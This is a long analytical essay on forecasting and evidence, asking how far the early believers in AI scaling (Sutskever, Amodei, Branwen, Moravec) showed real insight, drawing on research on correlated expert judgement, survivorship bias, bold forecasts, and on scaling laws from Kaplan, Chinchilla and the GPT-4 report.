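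Experts may tend to be more hopeful about the technology they study, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for hydrogen. The AI and climate experts may have been different people, so this doesn't show that any individual was generally too hopeful. But if we had only the four AI outcomes, we couldn't tell a good understanding of AI from optimism about technology in general, so we should look at more than one technology.

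The Institute compared the participants with two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Individual forecasters beat neither. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so their errors can't all have been shared. Even the median did not beat trend extrapolation, though there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule. Most participants therefore did not demonstrate an edge by the standard set earlier, which requires a forecaster to do better than a mechanical rule. However, many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suit simple rules. The comparison also covers all 38 questions, so we can't tell from it how extrapolation would have done on the four AI outcomes alone.

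The Institute also tested whether accurate forecasters held particular views about the distant future. It divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Asking the participants with the best records so far would therefore not have revealed how dangerous AI will be this century. This evidence is limited, because 38 questions measure a person's skill imprecisely, which would hide a modest correlation, and most of the questions weren't about AI. More questions will resolve in 2030, including some about AI.

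### Agreement among people

By the formula, 100 judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two independent judges. Clemen and Winkler described upper limits like this as "remarkably low". *Majority rules*, a review of experiments, reports that people consistently fail to discount correlated opinions. In one experiment, the researchers even told some participants that the forecasters' errors had a correlation of about 0.8.

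Experts' judgments are often highly correlated. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, list earlier measurements of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. In another study, 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages of advertising it would sell, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. At that correlation, 13 forecasts are worth about 1.6 independent ones. These studies measured agreement between opinions, though, and accurate experts will agree simply because they are accurate. Their errors may therefore have been less correlated than their forecasts.

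Broomell and Budescu modeled why experts agree. In their model, each expert's opinion is a weighted average of the available cues, such as medical tests or past sales, plus some random error. Experts agree more when they weight the cues similarly and less when their random errors are large, but the most important factor is how correlated the cues are. If the cues are perfectly correlated, only random error separates the experts' opinions, however they weight the cues.

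Two scaling believers who never met could still have had highly correlated errors, because much of their evidence came from OpenAI's models and scaling laws. If the scaling curves had flattened just beyond the measured range, everyone who relied on them would have been wrong at the same time.

Many of the people who believed in scaling were connected, and some were colleagues. Sutskever and Amodei worked at the same laboratory and could see the same unpublished results, and Branwen knew of their views, so counting their three forecasts as independent would overstate the evidence. Moravec's forecast is more likely to be independent, because he reasoned from the falling price of computers in 1998, long before any GPT models existed. But Branwen had read Moravec, so Branwen's agreement with him adds less evidence than agreement from someone who hadn't read him.

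Talking to one another can make people's forecasts more correlated. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites an experiment in which people who could see each other's predictions gave more similar ones, and notes that this can make the crowd less accurate. A group of friends who read and discuss the same essays can become more confident without anyone learning anything new about neural networks.

Living and working together doesn't show that the believers got their views from each other. Someone who independently came to believe in scaling in 2018 had a good reason to apply for a job at OpenAI, and by 2021 would have looked like any other member of the group. To tell who formed the view independently, we need to know when each person formed it and what evidence they had at the time. Sharing evidence can also make every member of a group more accurate, while making their opinions less independent.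 The effective number never falls below one, so a group whose members all rely on the same excellent evidence is still as good a guide as its typical member.

No one seems to have measured how correlated the believers' errors were. If the correlation was 0.8, 20 believers were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and if it was 0.3, they were equivalent to three. In either case, hearing from the twentieth believer adds almost nothing to hearing from the first few. Broomell and Budescu describe an earlier result by Robin Hogarth, which showed that a new adviser can help more by being different from the existing ones than by being the most accurate person available. Two judges with a correlation of 0.9 count as 1.05 independent ones, while two with a correlation of 0.2 count as nearly 1.7. Someone who has already heard from an OpenAI researcher would therefore usually learn more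 from a well-informed outsider than from a second OpenAI researcher.

The language researchers who doubted scaling in 2022 were a large majority, but their views also count as only a few independent opinions. They had similar training, went to the same conferences and had spent years on methods that scaling threatened to make unnecessary. Counting heads therefore overstates how outnumbered the believers were.

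### Forecasts that were partly separate tests

The believers can fairly reply that they could have been wrong about any one of prediction error, skills and funding while being right about the others. Someone who made explicit forecasts about several of these therefore passed more than one test, and the correlation between benchmark scores overstates how related the tests were.

Suppose a believer in scaling correctly forecast benchmark scores, spending on training, progress in image generation and the public's reaction, and that each correct forecast alone would double the odds that the believer had an informational edge. If the forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.73, the four forecasts count as about 1.25 independent ones and raise the probability of an edge from 20% to 37%. If the correlation is 0.3, they count as about 2.1 and raise the probability from 20% to 52%.

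The tournament gives some reason to think that forecasting spending was a partly separate test from forecasting benchmark scores. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the participants' forecasts of spending on AI training with the figures Epoch AI used in its own model. Epoch assumed that spending would grow by 34% to 91% a year. The superforecasters' forecasts implied growth of 6% to 11%, and the experts' implied 6% to 20%. The experts had forecast much higher benchmark scores than the superforecasters but only slightly higher spending, which suggests that being right about one didn't guarantee being right about the other. However, the two comparisons involve somewhat different groups of experts, because few AI experts had answered the spending questions and people from outside AI were included.

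Forecasts of spending still weren't fully independent of the other forecasts. Impressive models attracted investment, so a forecaster who was right about models' skills was more likely to be right about spending. For the same reason, a profit on AI shares partly reflects the same trend.

Forecasts of timing can also separate people who otherwise agree. If two believers both expected a program to win gold at the Olympiad, one by 2025 and the other by 2040, the 2025 result confirms only the first believer's forecast. But timing errors are likely to be correlated too, since faster progress than expected tends to make many milestones arrive early. All four of the tournament's AI outcomes went further than either group had thought likely.

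Whether success in images, speech or robotics counts as a separate test depends on why abilities improve together. Epoch AI's article on the components of benchmark scores distinguishes a "deep" world from a "contingent" one. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves everything. In the contingent world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and scores rise together only because customers want models that do everything and companies pay for the work. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Epoch sees slight evidence for the contingent world in the Claude models, because Anthropic's focus on coding did not also make them exceptional at advanced mathematics.

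In a deep world, someone who predicted that larger networks would produce better text and better images made nearly the same forecast twice. In a contingent world, success in images required its own research and data, so the image forecast was more of a separate test. But the two forecasts would still share a risk, because both would depend more on companies' willingness to pay for such work, which would affect text, images and robotics alike. That risk would come more from investors and customers than from how neural networks learn.

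Forecasts about public reaction and law are probably the least closely related to benchmark scores, because a person can understand neural networks very well and know nothing about how a legislature works. Metaculus has reviewed its forecasts on AI, which include many such questions. The review covered 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 questions about dates or quantities, on subjects including model capabilities, company funding, legislation and export bans. On the yes-or-no questions, its users' combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.207. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

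Metaculus simulated how much such a score could vary by chance, assuming that all 64 questions resolved independently. If the errors had an average correlation of only 0.1, the 64 questions would count as about nine independent ones, and chance could explain much larger differences in the score. That is still several times as many independent questions as the one or two that a long list of benchmark successes provides.

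## How selection decides which forecasters get credit

We are examining the scaling believers because they were right. If neural networks had stopped improving in 2019, few people would now read what those believers wrote, and we might be asking how far to trust the supporters of some other idea. Survivorship bias is the distortion caused by remembering and examining only the forecasters who turned out right.

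Suppose there are 50 schools of thought about how to build capable AI, and each independently has a 5% chance of being right by luck. The chance that all of them are wrong is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. So about 92% of the time, the public will have at least one successful school to admire, even if nobody in the field has an edge.

Now suppose exactly one school has an edge and is right 80% of the time. On average, 49 × 0.05 = 2.45 of the others will be right by luck. A school that turns out to be right then has a 0.8 / (0.8 + 2.45), or about 25%, chance of being the one with the edge.

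Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The likelihood ratio is 80/5 = 16, which is strong evidence, but the prior odds are only 1 to 49. Selection leads people to overestimate this prior, because someone who meets only the winning school forgets the other 49 and starts from a probability much higher than 2%.

Naming a school in advance raises the 25% chance that it had the edge only if the person naming it had a good reason. If someone in 2018 had drawn the school's name from a hat, the chance would still be 25% after the school succeeded. If someone had studied the schools' arguments and given this one a 20% chance of having the edge, the same success would raise that to 80%. Recording the name in advance also keeps people from raising the prior afterwards, when the winner's arguments look better than they did at the time.

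The answer also depends on how the other schools did, and on whether we are sure that any school has an edge.

| What we assume | We know only that this school was right | We also know the other 49 were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One school certainly has an edge | 25% | 61% |
| There is a 50% chance that one school has an edge | 14% | 21% |

The other schools' failures are evidence that the winner had the edge. If the winner was merely lucky, the school with the edge must have failed, which happens only 20% of the time. This reasoning is much weaker if it's possible that no school had an edge.

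A 5% chance of being right by luck is probably too low for the scaling bet, because it was a bet that a trend would continue. The earlier rough estimate for five tenfold increases in scale was 33%. Using that figure lowers the likelihood ratio from 16 to 2.4, so success raises the probability for one school among 50 from 2% to just under 5%. But 50 may be too many, since there is no agreed way to count schools of thought. With only five, each would start at 20%, and success would raise that to the 38% calculated earlier.

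Survivorship can also mislead us about which methods work. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (2021) illustrates this with a diagram of successes and failures, some of which share a feature. Anyone who sees only the successes can't tell whether the feature is just as common among the failures. This is another reason to look for people who extrapolated trends that later stopped.

### When a correct bold forecast is a bad sign

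In the example so far, the lucky schools were no worse than other schools without an edge. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argued that people who correctly predict an extreme outcome may have worse judgement than those who don't. They supported this with a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and a set of professional economic forecasts.

The model depends on how people respond to unreliable evidence. Extreme outcomes are rare, so someone who takes all the available information into account will seldom predict one. Someone who overreacts to a promising sign will predict them often, so they are more likely to have predicted the few that occur.

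An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose sales of new products follow a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the average. A market test estimates each product's sales, with a random error that varies as much as the sales do. Half the variation in test results is then noise, so the best forecast is half the test result. A careful forecaster halves each result, while a hasty one takes it at face value. A product counts as a hit if its sales are at least two standard deviations above average, as about one in 44 are.

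| | Careful forecaster | Hasty forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Share of actual hits that the forecaster predicted | 6% | 64% |
| Share of predicted hits that came true | 61% | 18% |

The hasty forecaster's average squared error is twice the other forecaster's, yet he predicts ten times as many of the hits. If the two types are equally common, someone who correctly predicted a particular hit has a 91% chance of being hasty. Readers could identify him from his full list of forecasts, because 82% of the hits he predicted never happened.

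The laboratory experiments showed a similar pattern. Denrell (2013) discussed the research in a *Harvard Business Review* interview, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*. According to the magazine's summary, people who made wild but successful bets in the laboratory became known for those successes but were on average the worst predictors. Denrell thought personality seemed to explain the wild predictions there. In ordinary life, forecasters can have other motives, such as wanting to appear on television.

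The professional forecasts came from the *Wall Street Journal*, which had about 50 economists predict inflation, unemployment and other figures every six months. Denrell and Fang used seven consecutive surveys, from July 2002 to July 2005. They counted an outcome as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the economists' average prediction, and compared each economist's success on extreme outcomes with their overall accuracy. Economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes were less accurate overall. The economist with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, while the others missed by 17.4%.

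*That guy who called the big one?* (Keohane, 2011), a newspaper article on the research, describes one of these economists, Sung Won Sohn. Sohn visited a company that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, concluded that people must have money to spend, and raised his forecasts of growth and inflation for 2005. Most of his colleagues expected both to fall. He was right and came first in the survey, after coming 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two.

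Keohane's other example is Nouriel Roubini, the economist famous for predicting the 2008 financial crisis. In January 2009 Roubini said that oil would stay below $40 a barrel all year, and it ended the year near $80. In March he expected the S&P 500 index of American shares to fall below 600, but it closed the year above 1,115. Keohane was looking for mistakes, so these misses may be unrepresentative, and they don't show how Roubini's whole record compares with other economists'.

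Denrell and Fang found a correlation of 0.53 in their survey data between success on extreme outcomes and average error. An unsigned review on the finance blog Daily Speculations objected that this is a statistical artefact, because people who often stray from the average prediction will naturally have larger errors. The model implies more or less the same thing, so the objection explains the result rather than refuting it. But the result does depend on how accurate the average prediction is. Straying from it leads to larger errors if it is usually close to the truth, and in a period with many large surprises the bold economists might have done better. The reviewer also complained, fairly, that three years of data were too few. Seven surveys of about 50 people can't show much about how bold forecasters do over a career.

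Fang also applied the argument to technology in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, her business school's summary of the research. She warned against blindly following someone who had correctly predicted the rise of a disruptive technology. She thought companies might end up promoting managers who had made a series of overconfident predictions and ignored the available data.

### The forecaster's dilemma

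Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, showed that the problem arises even when judges look up every forecast made for the events they care about. If they consider only the occasions when something extreme happened, a forecaster who always exaggerates can beat one who uses the evidence as well as possible.

They demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise. The noise accounts for two thirds of the variation. One forecaster knows the predictable part and reports it. Another always predicts the average, 0. The "extremist" also knows the predictable part but always adds 2.5, which is two and a half times the standard deviation of the outcomes.

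| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the predictable part | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always predicts the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest outcomes. When the outcome is 2, for example, the predictable part averages only about a third of that, or 0.67, because such a high outcome usually required some lucky noise. The first forecaster is therefore about 1.33 too low on average, while the extremist's forecasts average 3.17, which is only 1.17 too high. The judges chose occasions when the noise was large and positive, which gave an advantage to anyone who habitually guesses high.

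Asking for probabilities instead of single numbers doesn't remove the problem. Lerch and colleagues explain that if a score counts only outcomes above some threshold, forecasters get the best expected score by claiming the outcome is certain to exceed it. They lose nothing when they are wrong, because those outcomes aren't scored.

The same practice is unfair to people who failed to predict an event. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public before an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. A language researcher who in 2019 put the chance of large gains from scale at 25% may also have made a reasonable estimate, and we can't tell from one event.

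Lerch and colleagues recommend sorting cases by what people forecast instead of by what happened. For the scaling believers, this would mean collecting every prediction of a large advance in AI and counting how many came true. Almost nobody keeps such a list. On the podcast Freakonomics, the economist Steven Levitt pointed out that people who make a wild prediction that comes true have every reason to keep mentioning it, while hardly anyone gains by bringing up the false ones. His mother, who predicted a stock market crash every year, was right twice in 15 years and talked a lot about those two predictions.

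### Differences between economic surprises and scaling

These results apply only partly to the scaling bet. Lerch and colleagues found that the extremist's advantage disappears when the predictable part is large compared with the noise. If noise made up only a tenth of the variation in their example, the first forecaster would predict 1.8 on average when the outcome was 2, and the extremist would predict 4.3. Prediction error in language models was closer to this low-noise case, because it followed a smooth curve over a wide range of model sizes. The link between lower error and useful skills was much noisier, so the believers' success in predicting those skills could more easily reflect a habit of expecting a lot.

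Denrell and Fang measured boldness by distance from other forecasters. By that measure, both Sohn and the believers in scaling were bold, but Sohn departed from his colleagues because of a hunch about jeans, whereas the believers extended a measured trend in their field's data. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, both experts and superforecasters underestimated the four AI outcomes. When most forecasters are wrong in the same direction, a person can be an outlier without overreacting to anything.

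Denrell made an exception for Nate Silver, who correctly predicted the result in all 50 states in the 2012 US presidential election. He considered Silver a good forecaster because Silver had said roughly what many others were saying, but more precisely. Unlike the wider claim that scale would lead to human-level intelligence, the published scaling laws had some of this precision, and other people could check them.

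A long trend can also bring undeserved credit to forecasters who, rather than guessing wildly, habitually expect every trend to continue. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who tested about 300 political experts over two decades, told Freakonomics that very unpredictable places often look predictable for a long time. Anyone who said each year that Hosni Mubarak would still be president of Egypt had an excellent record until 2011.

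### The bets that failed

To estimate the believers' prior, we need to know what other people predicted. *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the predictors put it 15 to 25 years away, whatever year they were writing in, and experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. With so many predicted dates, some will seem prophetic whenever AI makes rapid progress. This should lower the credit we give Moravec for naming the 2020s. He reasoned from the price of computers, which was better than picking a date a comfortable distance away, but we remember him partly because his decade turned out to be right.

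Many of the failed bets were serious. In 1984 Douglas Lenat, a leading AI researcher of his generation, started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand as logical statements that a computer could reason with. He believed machines could not learn well until they already knew a great deal. He and his colleagues added millions of these statements, and he worked on the project until he died in 2023. Cyc had some commercial uses but never became the general foundation for AI he had hoped for. Other researchers expected to make progress by simulating the brain in biological detail, or by combining hand-written rules with learning.

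Some rivals of the pure scaling view did very well. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, presented in 2020, used a network designed for the task to predict the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments. So we can't rely on the more favourable column of the table above, which requires that only the scaling school was right.

OpenAI made several bets of its own. In 2016 its leaders said they wanted to build a robot that could do basic housework, a program that could understand language, and a single agent that could learn many different games. That December the company released Universe, software that let AI agents practise on games and websites through a virtual keyboard and mouse, but it later abandoned the project. Its robotics team taught a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube in 2019, but OpenAI had closed the team by 2021, saying that robotics lacked the rich data available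 in other fields. OpenAI Five, a system for playing the video game *Dota 2*, beat the world champions in 2019, but it could play only that game.

A company with five projects, each with an independent 20% chance of a great success, has a 67% chance of at least one. So OpenAI's eventual success with language is weaker evidence that its leaders could tell which project would work than if language had been their only bet. But several of OpenAI's projects reflected a belief in computing power. OpenAI Five used a fairly standard learning method with enormous amounts of practice, and its victory was evidence for scale. OpenAI's early history casts more doubt on its staff's ability to choose the right application than on their general view that more computing power would help.

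The believers made mistakes that people rarely mention. Moravec expected general-purpose robots roughly as intelligent as a lizard to be doing household chores by about 2010. Branwen thought it would be hard to justify models much beyond 100 billion parameters, although he has left a record of scored forecasts that includes his misses.

In 2018 Amodei and his colleague Danny Hernandez reported in *AI and Compute* that the computing power used in the largest training runs had been doubling every three and a half months since 2012. They thought this could well continue for some time. At that pace, the largest run would have grown several hundredfold between autumn 2017, when DeepMind released its Go program AlphaGo Zero, and GPT-3's release in 2020. GPT-3 used at most a few times as much computing power as AlphaGo Zero. Amodei and Hernandez had not given a firm forecast, so this isn't a clear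 failure. But it is useful evidence, because a trend that impressed the believers soon slowed down, which suggests that they were not especially good at telling which trends would last.

These examples came from a search for mistakes, so they don't give a hit rate. A search for forgotten successes might find just as many.

### Few people, early commitment and high stakes

A defender of the believers can reply that very few people held their view, several stated it in advance, and they staked their careers on it, so they were nothing like a crowd of people buying lottery tickets.

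The number of people who believed in scaling matters less than the number of serious minority views that existed. If ten people out of ten thousand hold a view, it is surprising when those particular ten are right. But there may have been dozens of other small groups, each with its own unpopular idea, and one of them was likely to be right about something. However, Levitt observed that pension fund managers like to make the same predictions as everyone else, because nobody can then blame them much for a mistake. If academic researchers dismissed scaling for similar reasons, their disagreement was only weak evidence against it, and an outsider in 2019 could reasonably have given the idea a higher prior than its popularity suggested.

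The best part of the defence is that Sutskever and Amodei stated their view early and acted on it before GPT-3, so nobody can accuse them of adopting it afterwards. They also had reasons that others could assess, including the measured scaling laws. If a well-informed reader in early 2020 would have given them a 20% chance of having an edge, then 20% is the right prior, however many rival schools there were. That judgement is hard to recover by asking people today how convincing the arguments looked in 2020, because they know the result. Written assessments from the time would be much better evidence, and the cool reception of GPT-3 suggests that many readers would have given a low figure.

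Staking a career on an idea shows that someone sincerely believes it, which rules out people who make wild predictions only for attention, but it doesn't show that the belief is well founded. Lenat, for example, gave almost 40 years to Cyc. Denrell thought that people who make bold predictions often have a high tolerance for risk, and such people will also stake their careers more readily. Some scaling believers also risked less than "staking a career" suggests, because a talented machine-learning researcher whose laboratory failed in 2020 could easily have found another well-paid job.

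### How early credit can create a later edge

Success changes what people can do next, though the discussion so far has treated a forecaster's ability as fixed. Denrell said in an interview that luck often leads to more luck, since a firm that has had a lucky year starts the next one with an advantage.

Venture capital firms invest in young companies, and a good result for them is an initial public offering (IPO), when a company first sells shares to the public. In *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2020) found that each additional IPO among a firm's first ten investments predicted an IPO rate up to 8% higher on its later investments, though the effect faded over time.

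Venture capital firms that succeed early also tend to do better later, but the details suggest that skill is not the main reason. Early success came largely from investing in the right industries and places at the right time, and firms that had done this once were not unusually good at doing it again. After early successes, they invested at later stages and alongside larger groups of other investors. Nanda, Samila and Sorenson concluded that the results fit an explanation based on access. Founders and other investors want to work with a firm that has a good reputation, so it sees better opportunities, and its later investments do better even if the first ones were lucky.

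Something similar could happen to forecasters. Suppose two people have the same ability, and each has a 50% chance of being right about AI. One guesses correctly and a leading laboratory hires him. There he sees unpublished results that raise his chance of being right next time to 70%, while the other person's chance stays at 50%. Across many such pairs, past success would predict future success, even though the two people in each pair started out equal. It would also be sensible to listen more to the lucky one as long as he could still see unpublished results.

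Many scaling believers gained access of this kind because they worked at the leading laboratories and saw the results of new training runs months before the public. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, became well known for his AI forecasts and then as an investor. Someone who gained such access by luck may now have a real informational edge. So when we decide whether to trust a forecaster today, what he can see now may matter more than why he was right in 2020.

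But fame doesn't always bring useful information. Roubini's success with the financial crisis gave him an audience, which doesn't help anyone predict the price of oil. Keohane cites research suggesting that a correct forecast can make people overconfident and lead them to make bolder, less accurate ones. A famous believer in scaling who has left the AI labs, or who now comments on politics and economics, may still have an audience but no longer have useful information.

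When early success makes later success more likely, the most successful people may not be the most able. Denrell and Liu showed in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* that when skill alone cannot produce an extreme result, the highest performers can have lower expected ability than people who did fairly well. *Top performance and strategic opportunities*, a later summary of the research, adds that even a long run of success may mainly indicate strong rich-get-richer effects. The most celebrated scaling believers may therefore be worse guides than less famous people who made moderate forecasts and were right fairly often.

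Early success brings advantages, so it should also change how we judge later failures. In *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders*, Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2022) studied cases in which one success makes the next more likely. They found that someone who succeeds and then fails can have lower expected ability than someone who fails twice, because the first person failed despite having an advantage. By the same reasoning, a wrong forecast from a believer with access to a leading laboratory should lower our trust in them more than the same mistake would for an outsider, and a correct forecast should raise our trust less than it would for an outsider.

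## Whether the believers were right for the reasons they gave

A correct forecast is better evidence of an informational edge if it came true for the reasons the forecaster gave. Suppose a doctor predicts that a new drug will cure a patient. The hospital runs out of the drug, a surgeon operates instead, and the patient recovers. The doctor was right about the recovery, but we have no more reason than before to trust his predictions about drugs.

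We can test the scaling believers' reasons by asking whether the believers stated them before the result, whether the reasons were specific enough to yield numbers that could have turned out wrong, and whether the result came about in the way the believers described. The reasons pass these tests for prediction error. They do less well on how to spend a given amount of computing power, and they fail on which skills larger models would gain.

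### The power law

More than a year before GPT-2, researchers at Baidu, a Chinese technology company, published measurements of how error falls as training data grows. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, took leading networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They trained each on a small slice of its data, then on a slice twice as large, and so on over a range of a hundredfold to a thousandfold. In every field the error followed a power law, which means that multiplying the data by a fixed factor always multiplied the error by a fixed factor:

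error = a × (amount of data)^−b

Most existing theory gave b as 0.5 or 1, but the measured values were between 0.07 and 0.35, and Hestness and colleagues could not explain them. Better network designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. A laboratory could therefore make steady progress by buying data and computing power, whereas a better design depended on a good idea. Hestness and colleagues also expected the law to stop holding eventually, when error reached a floor set by mislabelled examples and by whatever nobody could predict from the data.

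OpenAI's version related error to computing power directly. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When each model was the best size for the computing power used to train it, C, the error was proportional to C^−0.05. Ten times the computing power therefore cuts the error by about 11% (10^−0.05 is about 0.89). A thousand times the computing power cuts it by about 29%, and halving it takes about a million times as much. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the published measurements and reports that nearly all studies fitting a curve of this simple form get an exponent of about −0.05.

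The 11% fall is in total error, some of which can never go away. Writers often have several good ways to continue a sentence, so no program could predict every word. If we subtract an estimate of this unavoidable part, the rest falls faster. The same survey gives an exponent of about 0.154 for one curve fitted this way, which means ten times the computing power removes about 30% of the avoidable error.

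The believers' reasons hold up well for prediction error. Kaplan and colleagues published their law, which gave a numerical forecast, in January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper. GPT-3's error fell roughly as the law implied, even though it used several factors of ten more computing power than they had tested. The publication dates don't show how much OpenAI's staff already knew about GPT-3 in January, since they were building it. But outsiders could have used the law to make the same forecast.

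### The wrong recipe

A laboratory with a fixed amount of computing power has to choose between a larger model and more text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, which is a word or part of a word:

computing power ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any increase in computing power on model size. With ten times the computing power, they advised making the model about 5.5 times larger and training it on only 1.8 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Developers built models much as they advised. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, also trained on 300 billion tokens.

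In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) showed that this recipe was wrong. They trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate, so each should increase about 3.2 times when computing power increases tenfold. After a thousandfold increase in computing power, the older recipe produces a model about five times larger than the newer one does, trained on about a fifth as much text.

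One of their methods used a formula with three parts:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and E is the error that no model can avoid. The second term is the extra error from a model that is too small, and the third is the extra error from too little text. With computing power fixed, doubling N means halving D. Error is lowest when a slightly larger model would reduce the second term by exactly as much as the lost text would increase the third. This keeps the two terms in a fixed proportion as computing power increases, so if α and β are about equal, N and D have to grow at about the same rate.

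Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter the size of Gopher and was trained with the same amount of computing, but it did better on a wide range of tests. It scored 67.5% on the MMLU benchmark, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

The earlier mistake came partly from the training schedule. A training program usually makes large adjustments to a network at first and small ones near the end, on a schedule the developer sets in advance. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, so their figures for short training came from partway through long runs, before the adjustments had become small. This made training on less text look worse than it was and distorted the comparison between model size and amount of data. Many of their models also had fewer than 100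 million parameters, and the best size for a given amount of computing power follows a slightly different pattern in larger models.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates how much computing power the mistake wasted. Switching to the newer recipe helped a model on the scale of GPT-2 as much as multiplying its computing power by 1.75, and one on the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, as much as multiplying it by four. PaLM's developers could therefore have reached the same error with a quarter of the computing power. But with an exponent of 0.05, a fourfold gain in computing power lowers error by only about 7%. A laboratory could follow the wrong recipe and still see its models improve, which is why the mistake didn't ruin the bet and may also be why it went uncorrected for two years.

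The recipe also led Kaplan and colleagues to expect that progress might end at a certain point, but it continued past that point. They noticed that two of their laws conflicted, because the amount of text grew too slowly under their recipe to support the falls in error that the law for computing power predicted. They calculated that the predictions would contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day, and conjectured that language models of this type might reach their best possible performance there. They described that point as many orders of magnitude away, but GPT-3 used about 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

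They warned that the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Even so, a believer who took this conjecture literally should have expected scaling to run out within one or two more tenfold increases after GPT-3. If model size and training text grow at the same rate, the conflict almost disappears, because their law for data then implies an exponent of 0.0475, close to 0.05. So anyone who stayed confident in 2020 was right to trust the trend, but could not have got that confidence from the paper's account of how it would end.

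### The forecast of GPT-4's error

The best evidence that the believers had private knowledge is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI wanted to know how well GPT-4 would perform before paying for the whole training run, because training such a model several times and keeping the best version would be too expensive. It trained smaller models in the same way, using at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and fitted a power law to their results, with an added constant for unavoidable error. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used this fit, without any partial results, to forecast the model's final error on a set of its own code that was not in the training data. According to the report, the forecast was highly accurate.

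Predicting GPT-4's final error was a much harder test than predicting that error would fall. Kaplan and colleagues had published exponents of 0.050 and 0.057 for two ways of measuring computing power. Over a ten-thousandfold increase, these imply that error would fall by 37% and 41%, so their forecasts of the final error would differ by about 6%. An outsider could have used these exponents to make a reasonable guess about the size of the fall. But only OpenAI had the small models trained by GPT-4's method, and outsiders did not know how much computing power GPT-4 would use.

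The forecast shows an edge in information more than in judgement, because the form of the curve was public and another competent team with the same small models could probably have made the same forecast. OpenAI published the forecast only together with the result, and outsiders can't check whether it made others that failed. That matters less here because a precise figure is hard to hit by chance, but a forecast published in advance would have been much better evidence.

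OpenAI also forecast one practical skill, programming. It predicted GPT-4's pass rate, the share of attempts that work, on a set of short problems called HumanEval. The company recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training finished, basing them on models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published plot shows a very accurate prediction for the third-easiest group. The predictions for the other groups were nearly as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

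The method works only for skills that small models already have to some extent. Researchers can't extend a curve of pass rates if the small models never pass, so they used problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once in many attempts. They could not have used the method to predict that GPT-4 would gain a skill that all the smaller models lacked.

OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, one of several tasks on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so anyone who had extrapolated it would have been wrong. Predicting the reversal could have shown understanding rather than a habit of extrapolation, but OpenAI did not claim to have foreseen it.

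### Where the reasons ran out

Branwen's reaction to GPT-3 shows how little believers could infer about a model's skills from their reasons for expecting scaling to work. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he wrote that the continuing benefits of size had surprised most people, including him. He had read the papers on scaling laws, but the performance of other large models, such as Google's T5 and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, had made him think the curves were starting to bend. He knew of no one who had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's skills would appear at the size they did, or who knew what still larger models would learn. He deserves credit for changing his mind and explaining why, since he had been highly sceptical of scaling when he first became interested in AI in 2004.

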